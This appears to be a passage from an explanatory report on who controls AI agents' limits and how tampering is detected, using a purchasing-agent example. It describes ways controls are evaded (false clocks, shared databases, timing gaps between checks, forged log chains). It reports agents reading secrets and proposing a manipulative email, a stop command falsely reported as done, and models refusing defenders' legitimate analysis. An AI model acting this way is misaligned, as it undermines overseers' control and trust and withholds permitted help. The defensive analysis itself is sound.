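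ARYA Labs deliberately attacked its boundary, but with an adversary it built itself. The Infinity Machine put capable language models under constant pressure to score well, and they targeted weaknesses in the scoring rules but did not attack the boundary, as far as Ganesan could see. An operator who has secured a control against tampering should therefore expect the next problem to be in what that control measures.

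### Limits on measured quantities

Some controls limit a physical quantity that they measure themselves, rather than evaluating actions. In normal operation, the flight computers of an Airbus A320 do not let the aircraft bank more than 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. Similar protections cover its speed and the angle at which its wings meet the air. The bank limit does not depend on the reason for a command, and it would also apply if an AI system were giving the commands.

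A gas network can have an even simpler control, a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pipe exceeds a set pressure. If the AI system from the earlier example raised its own ceiling from 4 bar to 5, a valve set to 4.4 bar would still open at 4.4. The software can't change that setting, because someone has to adjust the spring by hand.

For the purchasing agent, the closest equivalent is a separate bank account that the company tops up to €2,000 each morning and that has no overdraft. The bank refuses any payment that exceeds the balance, whether it is for one large order, the last of many small ones or a subscription that the payment service misread. The main advantage of limiting an outcome is that nobody has to list all the actions that could lead to it. The disadvantage is that the limit is crude, since the account would still have paid all four of the fraudulent toner invoices.

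The measurements a control relies on also have to come from somewhere the agent can't influence. A daily spending cap, for example, depends on the date. Li and colleagues gave coding agents a false time through one of the agents' tools, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A payment service that got the date from the agent could therefore start a new day's budget too early, so it needs its own clock.

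Even an independent measurement can be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, an automatic function that nobody had tampered with received false readings from a single angle sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A control that can act forcefully on a measurement needs more than one sensor and a way to handle conflicting readings.

### Where separation gives out

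Two separate components may still share a service, as the sandboxes in the OpenAI incident did. Khan's gate can force all network traffic through itself, but it does not cover shared file systems, shared memory or direct connections between programs on one computer, which the operator has to close separately. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel checks each agent's actions but does not address one agent weakening the controls on another. In the company, the payment service and the agent might use the same supplier database. If the agent can edit that database, it can replace a trusted supplier's bank details, and the payment service will then pay the wrong account with a valid signature.

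*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for authorising high-risk AI actions, explicitly assumes that an installation has no other paths. The operator has to establish this for each installation and check it again whenever someone adds a new tool or service.

An agent may also do something that the policy doesn't cover. If it accepts a supplier's offer by email, the company may owe the money before any request reaches the payment service. The service may also misread an order. If the agent requests €490 for software and the small print makes it €490 a month for a year, the service approves €490 but the company is committed to €5,880. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent's actions within set rules whatever the underlying model does. But the proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor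 reads each one correctly. The first assumption fails for the emailed acceptance, and the second fails for the software order.

Permission can depend on more than the amount. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) bases it partly on an action's history, such as which messages led to the action and who approved them. The company could use that history to require approval for any order placed with a supplier the agent first learned of through an unsolicited email.

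Even then, a monitor often can't determine what the company would have wanted. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor restricted to yes or no must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. It proposes holding back an action's effects while the agent continues working, then deciding once more is known. If the payment service held all orders until five o'clock, it could review the four toner orders together and ask the finance director about the new supplier before paying. The drawbacks are that nothing ships before five and that the service has to tell the agent about each refusal so that the agent doesn't plan around goods that will never arrive.

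The enforcement software can itself have faults. Dobrin and Chmiel's team wrote their kernel in Python, then rewrote it in Rust. Before switching, they confirmed that both versions gave identical results for 1,000 test requests. After the switch, the first full test of the live system found nine differences, some of them in the kernel's decisions. A separate program handles the parts of the policy that have to change during operation. In that program, an empty list of patterns allows everything for the path in question. The developers restrict who can make such a change, but it would be safer if an empty list allowed nothing.

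Stop functions have faults too. When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running, so an operator who relied on the report would have wrongly believed it had stopped.

### When refusing is dangerous

Fail-closed design assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is nearly always true when ordering office supplies, though a spare part for a cold store may be an exception. Doing nothing is often unsafe on a gas network. If the AI system loses contact with its enforcement point on a cold morning, it can't adjust the valves as demand changes. Neither high nor low pressure is a safe default, because pressure that is too high can damage pipes and pressure that is too low can put out burner flames in people's homes.

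An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers have to decide in advance what happens when a control fails. They can hand control to people, but that is a safe fallback only if those people are ready to take over. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. That design was defensible, because a protection that acts on false speeds can itself cause a crash. But the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

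For the gas network, the provider could let the system keep adjusting the pressure during an outage, but only within a narrow range, say 3.5 to 4 bar. A simple local device, independent of both the AI system and the enforcement point, would enforce the range. The network would then stay in service for a while.

A fallback like this can also create a bad incentive. Suppose the company lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to €1,000 without approval whenever the payment service is down, so that urgent repairs don't have to wait. The agent can then place larger orders during an outage than it normally can, so an agent looking for a way past the €500 limit has a reason to cause one. If the bank instead enforced a fallback limit of €100, an outage would only restrict the agent further. An outsider could still crash the service to stop the company from buying anything expensive, a risk Dobrin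 and Chmiel also accept for their kernel. Running a second copy of the payment service can reduce that risk, provided that both copies use the same record of the day's spending. Otherwise the agent could spend €2,000 a day through each copy.

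## Who may change a control, and by what procedure

Even if the payment service prevents the purchasing agent from changing the €500 limit, someone has to set it. In the example the finance director does, but the agent's developer, an outside assessor, a regulator or another automated system could do it instead. They differ in what they know about the risk, how fast they can act, what they gain from a looser limit, and whether they can enforce a decision.

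### Five candidates

The developer knows the agent best. It has seen the agent fail in testing and can build a limit into every copy it sells, but it doesn't know how much loss a particular customer can bear. It also sells more if the agent is allowed to do more. A developer can still act against its short-term interest. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold on 26 August. But OpenAI imposed the pause on itself and could decide alone when to end it.

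Outsiders also can't easily tell who inside a developer holds such power. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading developer controls its internal coding agents. They found nobody named as having authority to pause or restrict a model, or as writing the rules that sandboxes and access controls enforce. One role is allowed to widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but they found no role that is allowed to narrow it again. They stress that companies may have such people without having disclosed them.

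The deploying organisation is usually the best choice to set a spending cap, much as US rules leave trading limits to the broker-dealer. It knows its own suppliers, budget and staff, controls the bank account, and can change a cap in minutes. Because it wants the work done, it has a reason to set limits too loosely, but it also bears the loss.

An independent assessor has less to gain from a loose limit, but usually can only advise. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends that Anthropic use a bigger sample and more detailed answer options in its staff surveys on the use of its models. Assessors can also check whether a company follows its own procedure. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, requires companies to document, test and approve changes to AI models before deployment, and suggests that assessors examine a sample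 of the records. This check can uncover an unapproved change, but only after the company has made it.

A regulator has the most power and no sales to lose, but it is slow and knows little about any single installation. It could therefore set an outer limit that rarely needs changing, but not the cap for every purchasing agent in the country. Better information would help. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, Carlucci and colleagues want developers to give complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

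Only an automated system is fast enough to judge every action. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, preliminary experiments suggest that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested from the July incident. But an AI reviewer may have the same weaknesses as the agent it reviews. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that improves its own code subject to AI review, and lists shared blind spots as a limitation. An automated authority also has its own settings, so somebody still has to decide who may change them.

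| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High on the system, low on the customer | Hours to weeks | Sells more if the agent may do more | Strong over systems it hosts |
| Deploying organisation | High on its own business | Minutes | Wants the work done, but bears the loss | Strong over its own accounts |
| Independent assessor | Depends on access | Weeks to months | Small, unless the company can drop a critical assessor | Usually limited to withholding a certificate |
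| Regulator | Low on single installations | Months to years | Little commercial interest, some political pressure | Strong, within the law |
| Separate automated system | Limited to its inputs | Seconds | May share the agent's weaknesses | Strong if every action passes through it |

### Several authorities at once

A company does not have to choose just one authority. The developer can set an outer limit, the deployer a tighter one, and the agent may restrict itself further. Three rules combine these layers:

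- The effective cap is the minimum of all the caps.
- The permitted tools are the intersection of all the lists, so the agent may use a tool only if every layer allows it.
- The required approvals are the union of all the lists, so an action needs every approval that any layer demands.

Suppose the developer caps orders at €1,000 and the finance director caps them at €500. If the agent proposes a cap of €300 for itself, the cap is €300, the lowest of the three. If it proposes €800, the cap is €500. If the developer allows web search, ordering and email, and the company allows ordering, email and the supplier database, the agent may use only ordering and email. If the developer requires approval for every new supplier and the company requires it for every order above the cap, a €700 order from a new supplier needs both approvals.

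Under these rules, adding a layer can never loosen the result, but losing one can. If the company's settings file fails to load and the software takes the minimum of the remaining values, the cap doubles to €1,000. The payment service should therefore refuse orders until it has a valid entry from every required layer.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, apply the same idea to coding agents. They wanted agents to write some of the rules, because an outside authority often lacks the necessary details. They found 1,361 rules for agents in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Most concerned actions that other software can observe, but nearly three quarters of those made sense only with knowledge of the project or the task. For example, "Run the tests first" requires knowing which command runs the tests.

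ActPlane enforces rules in the core of the operating system. A privileged program loads the higher authority's rules before the agent starts. The agent may then add its own rules and later withdraw them, but a checker rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule. If an inherited rule forbids an action unless a condition holds, the checker also rejects any addition that would make the condition appear to hold. This would bar a purchasing agent from adding itself to the approvers, even if it left the approval rule unchanged.

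ActPlane ranks rules by when they arrive. Any rule loaded before the agent starts counts as coming from a higher authority, whether a person or another AI wrote it. ActPlane protects this ranking, but the company still has to make sure that the right person wrote the top-ranked rules. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, an AI wrote those rules, and they prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. About a quarter of that behaviour therefore remained, even though the agent could not weaken the rules.

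### When a stricter rule does harm

Taking the strictest value works only if moving the setting in one direction always makes it stricter. Gas pressure doesn't work this way, because it can be too high or too low. If the developer permits 3.0 to 3.6 bar and the network operator permits 3.7 to 4.0, no pressure satisfies both, and somebody has to decide in advance which layer's range takes priority.

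Rules can also block legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded pieces of coding work. It dealt correctly with 86 of the 114 that broke a rule, about twice as many as the best alternative, but wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 that broke none. In nearly all of those 18, the AI that translated the rules into code had made them too broad. ActPlane limits the damage by applying an agent's own rules only to that agent and the processes it starts. Without this restriction, a purchasing agent that lowered a cap shared by ten agents could stop the other nine from working.

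A control that can take action may do more damage than one that can only refuse. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose monitor mistook long-running work for a failure, repeatedly tried to repair the supposed fault, and disrupted operations. If the monitor had been limited to raising alarms, a person could have dismissed them.

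Strict filters can hinder defenders. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, reports that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's security team analyse the July intrusion because the evidence contained attack code. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the details, but such refusals are plausible because defenders may submit the same code as attackers.

The developer, the finance director and the head of purchasing should each be able to stop the agent alone, but restarting it should require all three to agree. If stopping it also required everyone's agreement, each added approver would make the stop button less useful.

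### One change, step by step

Suppose the company is moving offices and needs desks that cost €850 each. The office manager proposes raising the cap per order from €500 to €1,000 between 1 and 14 March. The proposal, which the agent could have drafted, gives the old value, the new value, the reason and the end date.

Next, someone in accounting checks the effect by applying the new cap to February's orders. Nine of the twelve orders that needed approval that month would have gone through without it, including an €820 duplicate that the finance director rejected. The daily cap would still limit unapproved spending to €2,000, but a fraudulent supplier could reach that sum with two orders instead of four. The assessment gives the finance director a reason to approve the increase only for the furniture supplier.

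The finance director can approve the change because someone else proposed it. If the finance director had proposed it, the managing director would have to decide. HITRUST's requirement is weaker on this point because it leaves the approval rules to the company's policy.

The director then signs the exact text of the change, including the dates and a serial number. As with a payment, the signature reveals any later alteration, and the serial number prevents anyone from resubmitting an old increase. But the director can still sign a bad change. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their safety kernel does not stop an operator who signs a malicious policy, though outsiders with the public key can detect it. They plan to support approval by several people but have not built it yet. Until they do, a company that wants two people to agree has to enforce that outside the kernel.

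On 1 March the payment service checks the signature and applies the new value. Someone tests it with two orders to the furniture supplier. The €950 order should go through and the €1,050 order should wait. On 15 March the service automatically returns to €500, which avoids the mistake of the trading firms that forgot to reverse temporary increases. Afterwards, a person who neither proposed nor approved the change reviews the larger orders.

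Replacing the model behind the agent should trigger the same procedure even if the cap stays at €500, because a new model may behave differently under the same cap. HITRUST counts such upgrades as changes and requires companies to read the release notes for models they buy. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, computer engineering professor Daniel Alabi goes further and argues for a new assessment whenever an agent gains capabilities during a long task.

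Some changes deserve less effort than this. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on building software by instructing AI, recommends quick review for routine updates and closer scrutiny for areas such as authentication and infrastructure. In the company, correcting an approver's phone number could take a minute, while adding an approver should require the full procedure.

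### Emergencies and OpenAI's 30-minute rule

If the cold store breaks down on a Saturday and needs an €1,800 part, the company should approve that one order and leave the cap alone. A deputy can approve the order if the finance director is away. If the cap must be raised, two people should sign off on the increase, it should expire on Monday morning, and someone should review it that day. One person alone should be able to lower a cap or stop the agent in an emergency.

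OpenAI responded similarly in July. On 20 July it blocked the ExploitGym evaluation and at first denied all outgoing network access to workloads on the affected research service. It then restored access case by case and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

In August OpenAI announced a rule for future alerts. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning now page staff around the clock about the most serious findings, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, which was not false. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it.

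The rule might also have helped on 19 July. A pause 30 minutes after that day's security alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets, if responders had known by then which runs to pause. A pause could take up to an hour even if everyone meets the targets, because OpenAI also allows 30 minutes for notifying staff after a monitor finds something. The company is working on software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers, and ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

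The rules for restarting are less definite. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its technical report lists the decisions a new protocol will cover, including pausing, isolating systems and approving restoration, but does not assign them to particular roles. Outsiders can't tell from this whether a team that wants to resume its evaluation may approve the restart itself.

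### When the authority fails

In May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, without approval. This control setting contains the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Gizmodo quotes xAI's statement that the change took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new prompt told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

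xAI reversed the change and explained that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. So xAI had an approval step, but at least one person could change the live prompt without going through it. A review process of this kind controls only the people who choose to use it.

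xAI promised more checks on its employees. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reports. That makes an unapproved change easier to spot if the published prompt is the one Grok is using. xAI did not disclose who made the change in May, so outsiders have only the company's word that nobody in charge had approved it.

An authority can also follow the procedure and still make poor decisions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists overtrust, approval fatigue and declining skills as reasons human checks weaken. A finance director who has approved 300 orders in a row without finding a fault will probably read the next one less carefully. Raising the cap so that only unusual orders need approval may improve the checks even though it loosens the limit.

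An AI system seeking approval can influence the approver even without trying to deceive. Help Net Security reports that reviewers tend to go along with the explanation a coding agent attaches to its work. The payment service should therefore show the finance director facts it gathered itself, such as the supplier's history and earlier prices, before showing the agent's reasons. Persuasion can also be deliberate. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents proposed a polite email asking a dataset's owner for access, but noted that this might be manipulation, and another agent vetoed the idea. The owner would have had no way of knowing that the request came from an agent acting outside its permitted task.

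### Control software that AI wrote

An approver's job becomes harder when AI has written the software that enforces the limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer has to read the extra code whether or not it is useful.

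One person can submit many changes in a day. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they join the shared code) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by AI. A reviewer working on nothing else for eight hours would have about 18 minutes for each of the 27. Individual changes can also be large. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 accepted pull requests for Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more work than an experienced developer could do in 24 hours without AI. The time estimates are rough because they came from three AI models.

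Anthropic has responded with an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The reviewer is useful, but it would have missed most of those bugs, and it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the changes.

A team at OpenAI has gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex agents. People may review the agents' changes but do not have to, and agents often merge their own work. The agents also write the evaluation software, the configuration of the automatic checks, and the tools that enforce the project's design rules, so the controlled system largely writes its own controls. *Zero Human-Written Code* (ZenML, 2026), a vendor's summary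 of a later talk by Lopopolo, reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week with no human code review. Lopopolo's article gives the 3.5 as a daily figure, which would make the increase about fourfold rather than twentyfold.

Lopopolo argues that when agents work much faster than people can check, correcting mistakes takes little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. The argument is reasonable for an internal test product, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment. It is much less convincing for a payment service, because correcting the code does not recover money that has already been sent.

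People can keep some authority without reading every line of code. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform owned by an operator with no formal software training. She approved plans before agents carried them out, decided which lessons they could store for later sessions, and made the final decision on every release. She also checked the tests by recreating faults to see whether the tests caught them. These steps did not catch everything. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate. If 10 of 100 checks never run and the other 90 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 100%. The study covers a single project and cannot show that the operator's methods reduced the number of faults.

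The finance director could test AI-written payment software in the same way, by submitting an order for €501, an order with a forged signature, and an order while the policy check is offline. None of these should go through without approval. But such tests are unlikely to find a hidden exception for one particular supplier. Somebody has to read the code to find one, which is a good reason to keep the part that enforces the cap very short.

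### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer keeps authority over a model only as long as it controls the copies. OpenAI could shut down the research model behind the July incident because the company had never released it. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all use of that model family had stopped, but six days later it found and shut down another version that was still running. It then moved the family's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. Finding every running version was difficult inside one company, and it is practically impossible once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights.

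Whoever runs a downloaded model can rewrite its instructions, remove its filters and retrain it. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, so each copy is subject only to the authority its user accepts. This freedom can be useful. According to MindStudio, Hugging Face's responders got around the refusals by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own computers.

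The purchasing agent's cap can survive this loss because it is in the payment service. If the company switches to a downloaded model, the developer's €1,000 layer disappears, but the finance director's €500 layer remains. A user who wants no limits has no such second layer. Banks, hosting companies and courts can still restrict what that user does with the model, but they have no authority over the copy's settings.

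### Does outside control concentrate power?

Someone who can change the limits on a widely used AI system has power over everyone who depends on it. The change to Grok's prompt, for example, reached users across X. Anthropic expects that further gains in AI could let a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and warns that such capabilities could serve authoritarian surveillance. A system that can never alter its own limits might then be an ideal tool for whoever sets them, which is a serious objection to giving one party all the authority.

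Dividing authority among people is a better answer to this problem than letting systems change their own controls. That would not solve the problem, because it would give power to the systems and, indirectly, to whoever trains them or can persuade them. With layered limits, neither the developer nor the deployer can loosen a cap that the other wants to keep, and an outside assessor can check the changes that both have signed.

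Layered limits offer less protection against misuse of the power to restrict. A developer can halt a customer's purchasing overnight by lowering its outer cap to zero. A contract can require notice and reasons, and the customer can keep a second supplier or a downloadable model in reserve. These protections are weak if only a few developers offer a capable enough system. Regulators could limit a dominant developer's right to restrict its customers, but they would have to let the developer act quickly when a system is dangerous.

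## Showing that a control has not been changed

An outside assessor who visits the company in April can read the purchasing agent's €500 cap in the settings file, but can't tell from the file who set the cap or whether it was the same throughout March. To show both, the company needs evidence the agent could not have forged. Ideally, the company's own administrators could not have forged it either.

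### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a limit in the file from 500 to 5,000 gives a completely different one. The company can store the fingerprint of the approved settings file and compare it with the fingerprint of the current file. The comparison shows whether the file has changed, but not which settings changed. The check fails if an intruder can replace the stored fingerprint along with the file.

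A digital signature solves the second problem by tying the fingerprint to the approver. The finance director holds a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The director's software combines the private key with the file's fingerprint to produce the signature. An assessor with the public key can confirm that the director's key signed exactly this file. If the agent changes the file, it needs a new signature, which it can't produce without the private key.

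A signature is much better evidence than a click in the agent's own chat window, because the agent's software writes the record of the click. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented law firm, which claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent during one month. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a permission. The firm's policy requires a prior permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, so this one email refutes the claim. The finance director should likewise sign on a device that the agent can't operate. Even then, the signature proves only that someone used the director's key, not that the director read the text.

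Signatures can also become less reliable over time as weaknesses are found in the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A company that must be able to prove in five years who approved a cap should therefore re-sign its existing records with one of these newer methods while the old signatures are still credible.

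### What the machine is running

The signed file may be correct while the payment service is using something else, such as an older version it loaded last week. Attestation addresses this problem by providing signed evidence of the software or settings a machine is actually running.

Dobrin and Chmiel's Unfireable Safety Kernel is a separate program that authorises an agent's actions. To detect changes to the kernel, a background program compares the running kernel's fingerprint with the expected one in a release list signed by the operator, and raises an alert if they differ. Further signatures link the released program to a particular version of its source code, so an outsider can trace the running program back to code that a person can read.

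The method depends on the operator's infrastructure being trustworthy. An intruder who controls the whole machine might make it report the approved fingerprint while running another program. Some computers have a security chip that measures the software at start-up and signs the result with a key that the software can't read, which makes the report harder to fake. But a measurement at start-up doesn't detect a later change to a cap in memory.

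### Three log entries

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. But the disk that stores the log usually has an administrator, who could edit old entries anyway. Each entry therefore contains the hash of the previous one, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

Suppose the finance director sets the cap to €500 in January, raises it to €1,000 for the office move on 1 March, and lowers it again on 15 March. We can replace the hash function with a toy rule that adds the cap to seven times the previous entry's fingerprint, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 1 in place of the previous fingerprint.

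| Entry | Date | Cap | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | €500 | 1 | 507 |
| 2 | 1 March | €1,000 | 507 | 561 |
| 3 | 15 March | €500 | 561 | 439 |

For the second entry, 1,000 + 7 × 507 is 4,549, which leaves a remainder of 561.

In April, someone changes the cap in the second entry to €2,000 to make an unapproved €1,900 order from early March look legitimate. That entry's fingerprint is now 564, but the third entry still records it as 561. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch there.

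The toy rule would be useless because a cap of €1,997 also gives 561. A real log applies a function such as SHA-256 to the whole entry, including the date and the approver's name.

The forger can then write 564 into the third entry and recalculate that entry's fingerprint, which becomes 460. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who noted the old final value of 439 can detect the change. Deleting the third entry is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI-written genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The company should therefore give the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone outside its control, such as the assessor.

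A secret key can also protect the chain, because a forger without it can't recalculate the fingerprints. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain with five kinds of tampering, including deleted, reordered and forged entries, and detected all 500 attempts. This result adds little to what the mathematics already shows. The protection ends when a forger obtains the key, so an administrator who has both the log and the key can rewrite the whole log undetected.

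*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes a log's latest fingerprint on a public blockchain, for use in disputes between organisations that trust no common party. This also exposes an operator who shows different versions of the log to different parties. The calculated cost is $2.30 per 100,000 recorded events. The paper considers ordinary write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The purchasing company could get most of the benefit by emailing the latest fingerprint, a single line of text, to its assessor every evening.

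### Ten minutes between two checks

NIST's catalogue of security controls, whose text Open Security Architecture reproduces, includes integrity checks at start-up, at security-relevant events or at a chosen frequency. Suppose the company checks hourly. The 10:00 check confirms that the settings file is the approved version. At 10:20 someone raises the cap per order from €500 to €5,000, at 10:25 the agent places a €1,900 order without approval, and at 10:30 the cap returns to €500. The 11:00 check misses the change because the file's fingerprint is the same as it was at 10:00.

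If the change came at a random moment, an hourly check would have a one in six chance of falling within those ten minutes, but someone who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero. Checking every five minutes would catch this change but might miss one that lasts two minutes, and the payment service needs the higher value only for the instant when it checks the order.

The remedy is to have one component make all changes to the cap and log each one before it takes effect. If it can't write to the log, it refuses the change. The log then shows changes at 10:20 and 10:30. An administrator who can edit the database directly might still bypass this component, so the payment service should also record the limit it applied to each order. An entry that reads "€1,900, limit €5,000" reveals the problem even if nobody knows when the limit changed.

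The log has a similar gap. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in repeated cycles, notes that nothing protects entries made after the last checkpoint from deletion. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to the assessor only in the evening, an intruder can delete both of the morning's entries at noon. The paper's design makes a checkpoint after every cycle, so at most one cycle's entries can be lost.

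### Recomputing a decision

Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel logs every action it allows and signs the entry with its own key. An intruder who took over the kernel could use that key to sign false entries. The operator therefore signs the chain of entries with a second key, which it creates and keeps outside the kernel, for example on a hardware token. The kernel receives only the public half of this key, so an intruder inside the kernel can't produce a chain that passes a check against it.

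The two signatures protect the record of a decision but do not show that the decision was right. A third party can check this by applying the signed policy to the same request. Suppose the policy requires approval above €500, and the log shows that the kernel allowed a €640 order without it. The third party would get "wait for approval". The mismatch proves that the kernel did not follow its policy, whether because of an intruder or a programming error.

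Dobrin and Chmiel write that any party with the operator's public key can do this, but the assessor also needs the policy in force at the time and the full request. To check the daily cap, the assessor also needs the day's earlier orders. The rules must always give the same result for the same inputs, which *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) makes a condition of its own design for authorising agents' actions. An AI model that reviews orders may not meet this condition, because its answer can vary between runs.

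The kernel logs only the actions it allows, so an assessor can't use the log to find legitimate orders that the kernel wrongly refused. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another authorisation system that runs outside the agent's computer, logs refusals too. It also lets a company erase personal details from old entries without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of those details rather than the details themselves.

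### What the ETSI standard requires

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025. The standard sets basic security requirements for AI systems. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, a distinction that matters for records of changes.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to create an audit trail that includes the operation and lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts. Developers must also release hashes of any model components they pass on, so that recipients can check the components. The organisation that runs the system must log "system and user actions". But the document only recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works, even though this is the provision that most directly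 concerns changed settings.

There is a good argument that the mandatory audit trail already covers such changes to prompts, since managing a prompt over its lifecycle includes editing it. The argument is weaker for other configuration, which the mandatory provision doesn't mention. The standard does require developers and operators to address the security risks of any new or updated setting, so a developer could have to assess a change that it doesn't specifically have to log.

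The purchasing agent's cap fits these provisions poorly because it is set in the payment software, not in the model. The duty to log user actions would probably cover an employee raising the cap, if the payment software counts as part of the AI system.

A guide that ETSI published in May 2025, for an earlier version of the provisions, is more specific. It suggests recording the date, user and description of each change, and alerting administrators when someone modifies a prompt that implements a safeguard. For critical systems with compliance requirements, it suggests write-once storage. These are examples, not requirements. The standard's logging provisions don't require chained hashes, signed entries or a copy outside the operator's control, so a text file that an administrator can edit might satisfy them.

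### What an intact record leaves out

Matching fingerprints would not have helped Knight Capital, whose untouched $2 million limit had no connection to the software that sent out orders.

A log can also be intact but incomplete. In another part of Zhao's invented case, the agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external emails, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. Zhao proves that no analysis of the agent's log alone can reliably detect such an omission. Suppose the agent sent only approved emails in one month, and in another month also sent an unapproved one but left it out of the log. The two logs could be identical, including every hash and signature. A method that reads only the log must then give the same verdict for both months, and unless that verdict is "undecidable", it is wrong for one of them.

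In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a real coding tool. They added a hash chain to the record aider keeps and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the AI model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed its check all 28 times. They also kept a second record, outside the tool, of the messages to and from the model and the programs the tool started. Comparing the two records exposed every falsehood. In a later test with rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

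Such gaps also occur without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. When three people judged each record by majority vote, they recognised only 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so these rates may not carry over to longer work. Dai and colleagues found no independently checkable record in any of the 16 agent frameworks they examined.

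For the purchasing agent, the bank statement can serve as the second record. If a payment appears on the statement but not in the log, either it bypassed the payment service or its log entry was lost. A log entry for a payment the bank never made is mistaken or fabricated. If employees use the same account, the statement doesn't show who made an unexplained payment, which is another reason to give the agent a separate account. The statement also doesn't show whether someone raised a cap and then restored it without placing an order. To detect that, the company needs a second record of changes to the settings, kept by someone other than the administrator who can make them.

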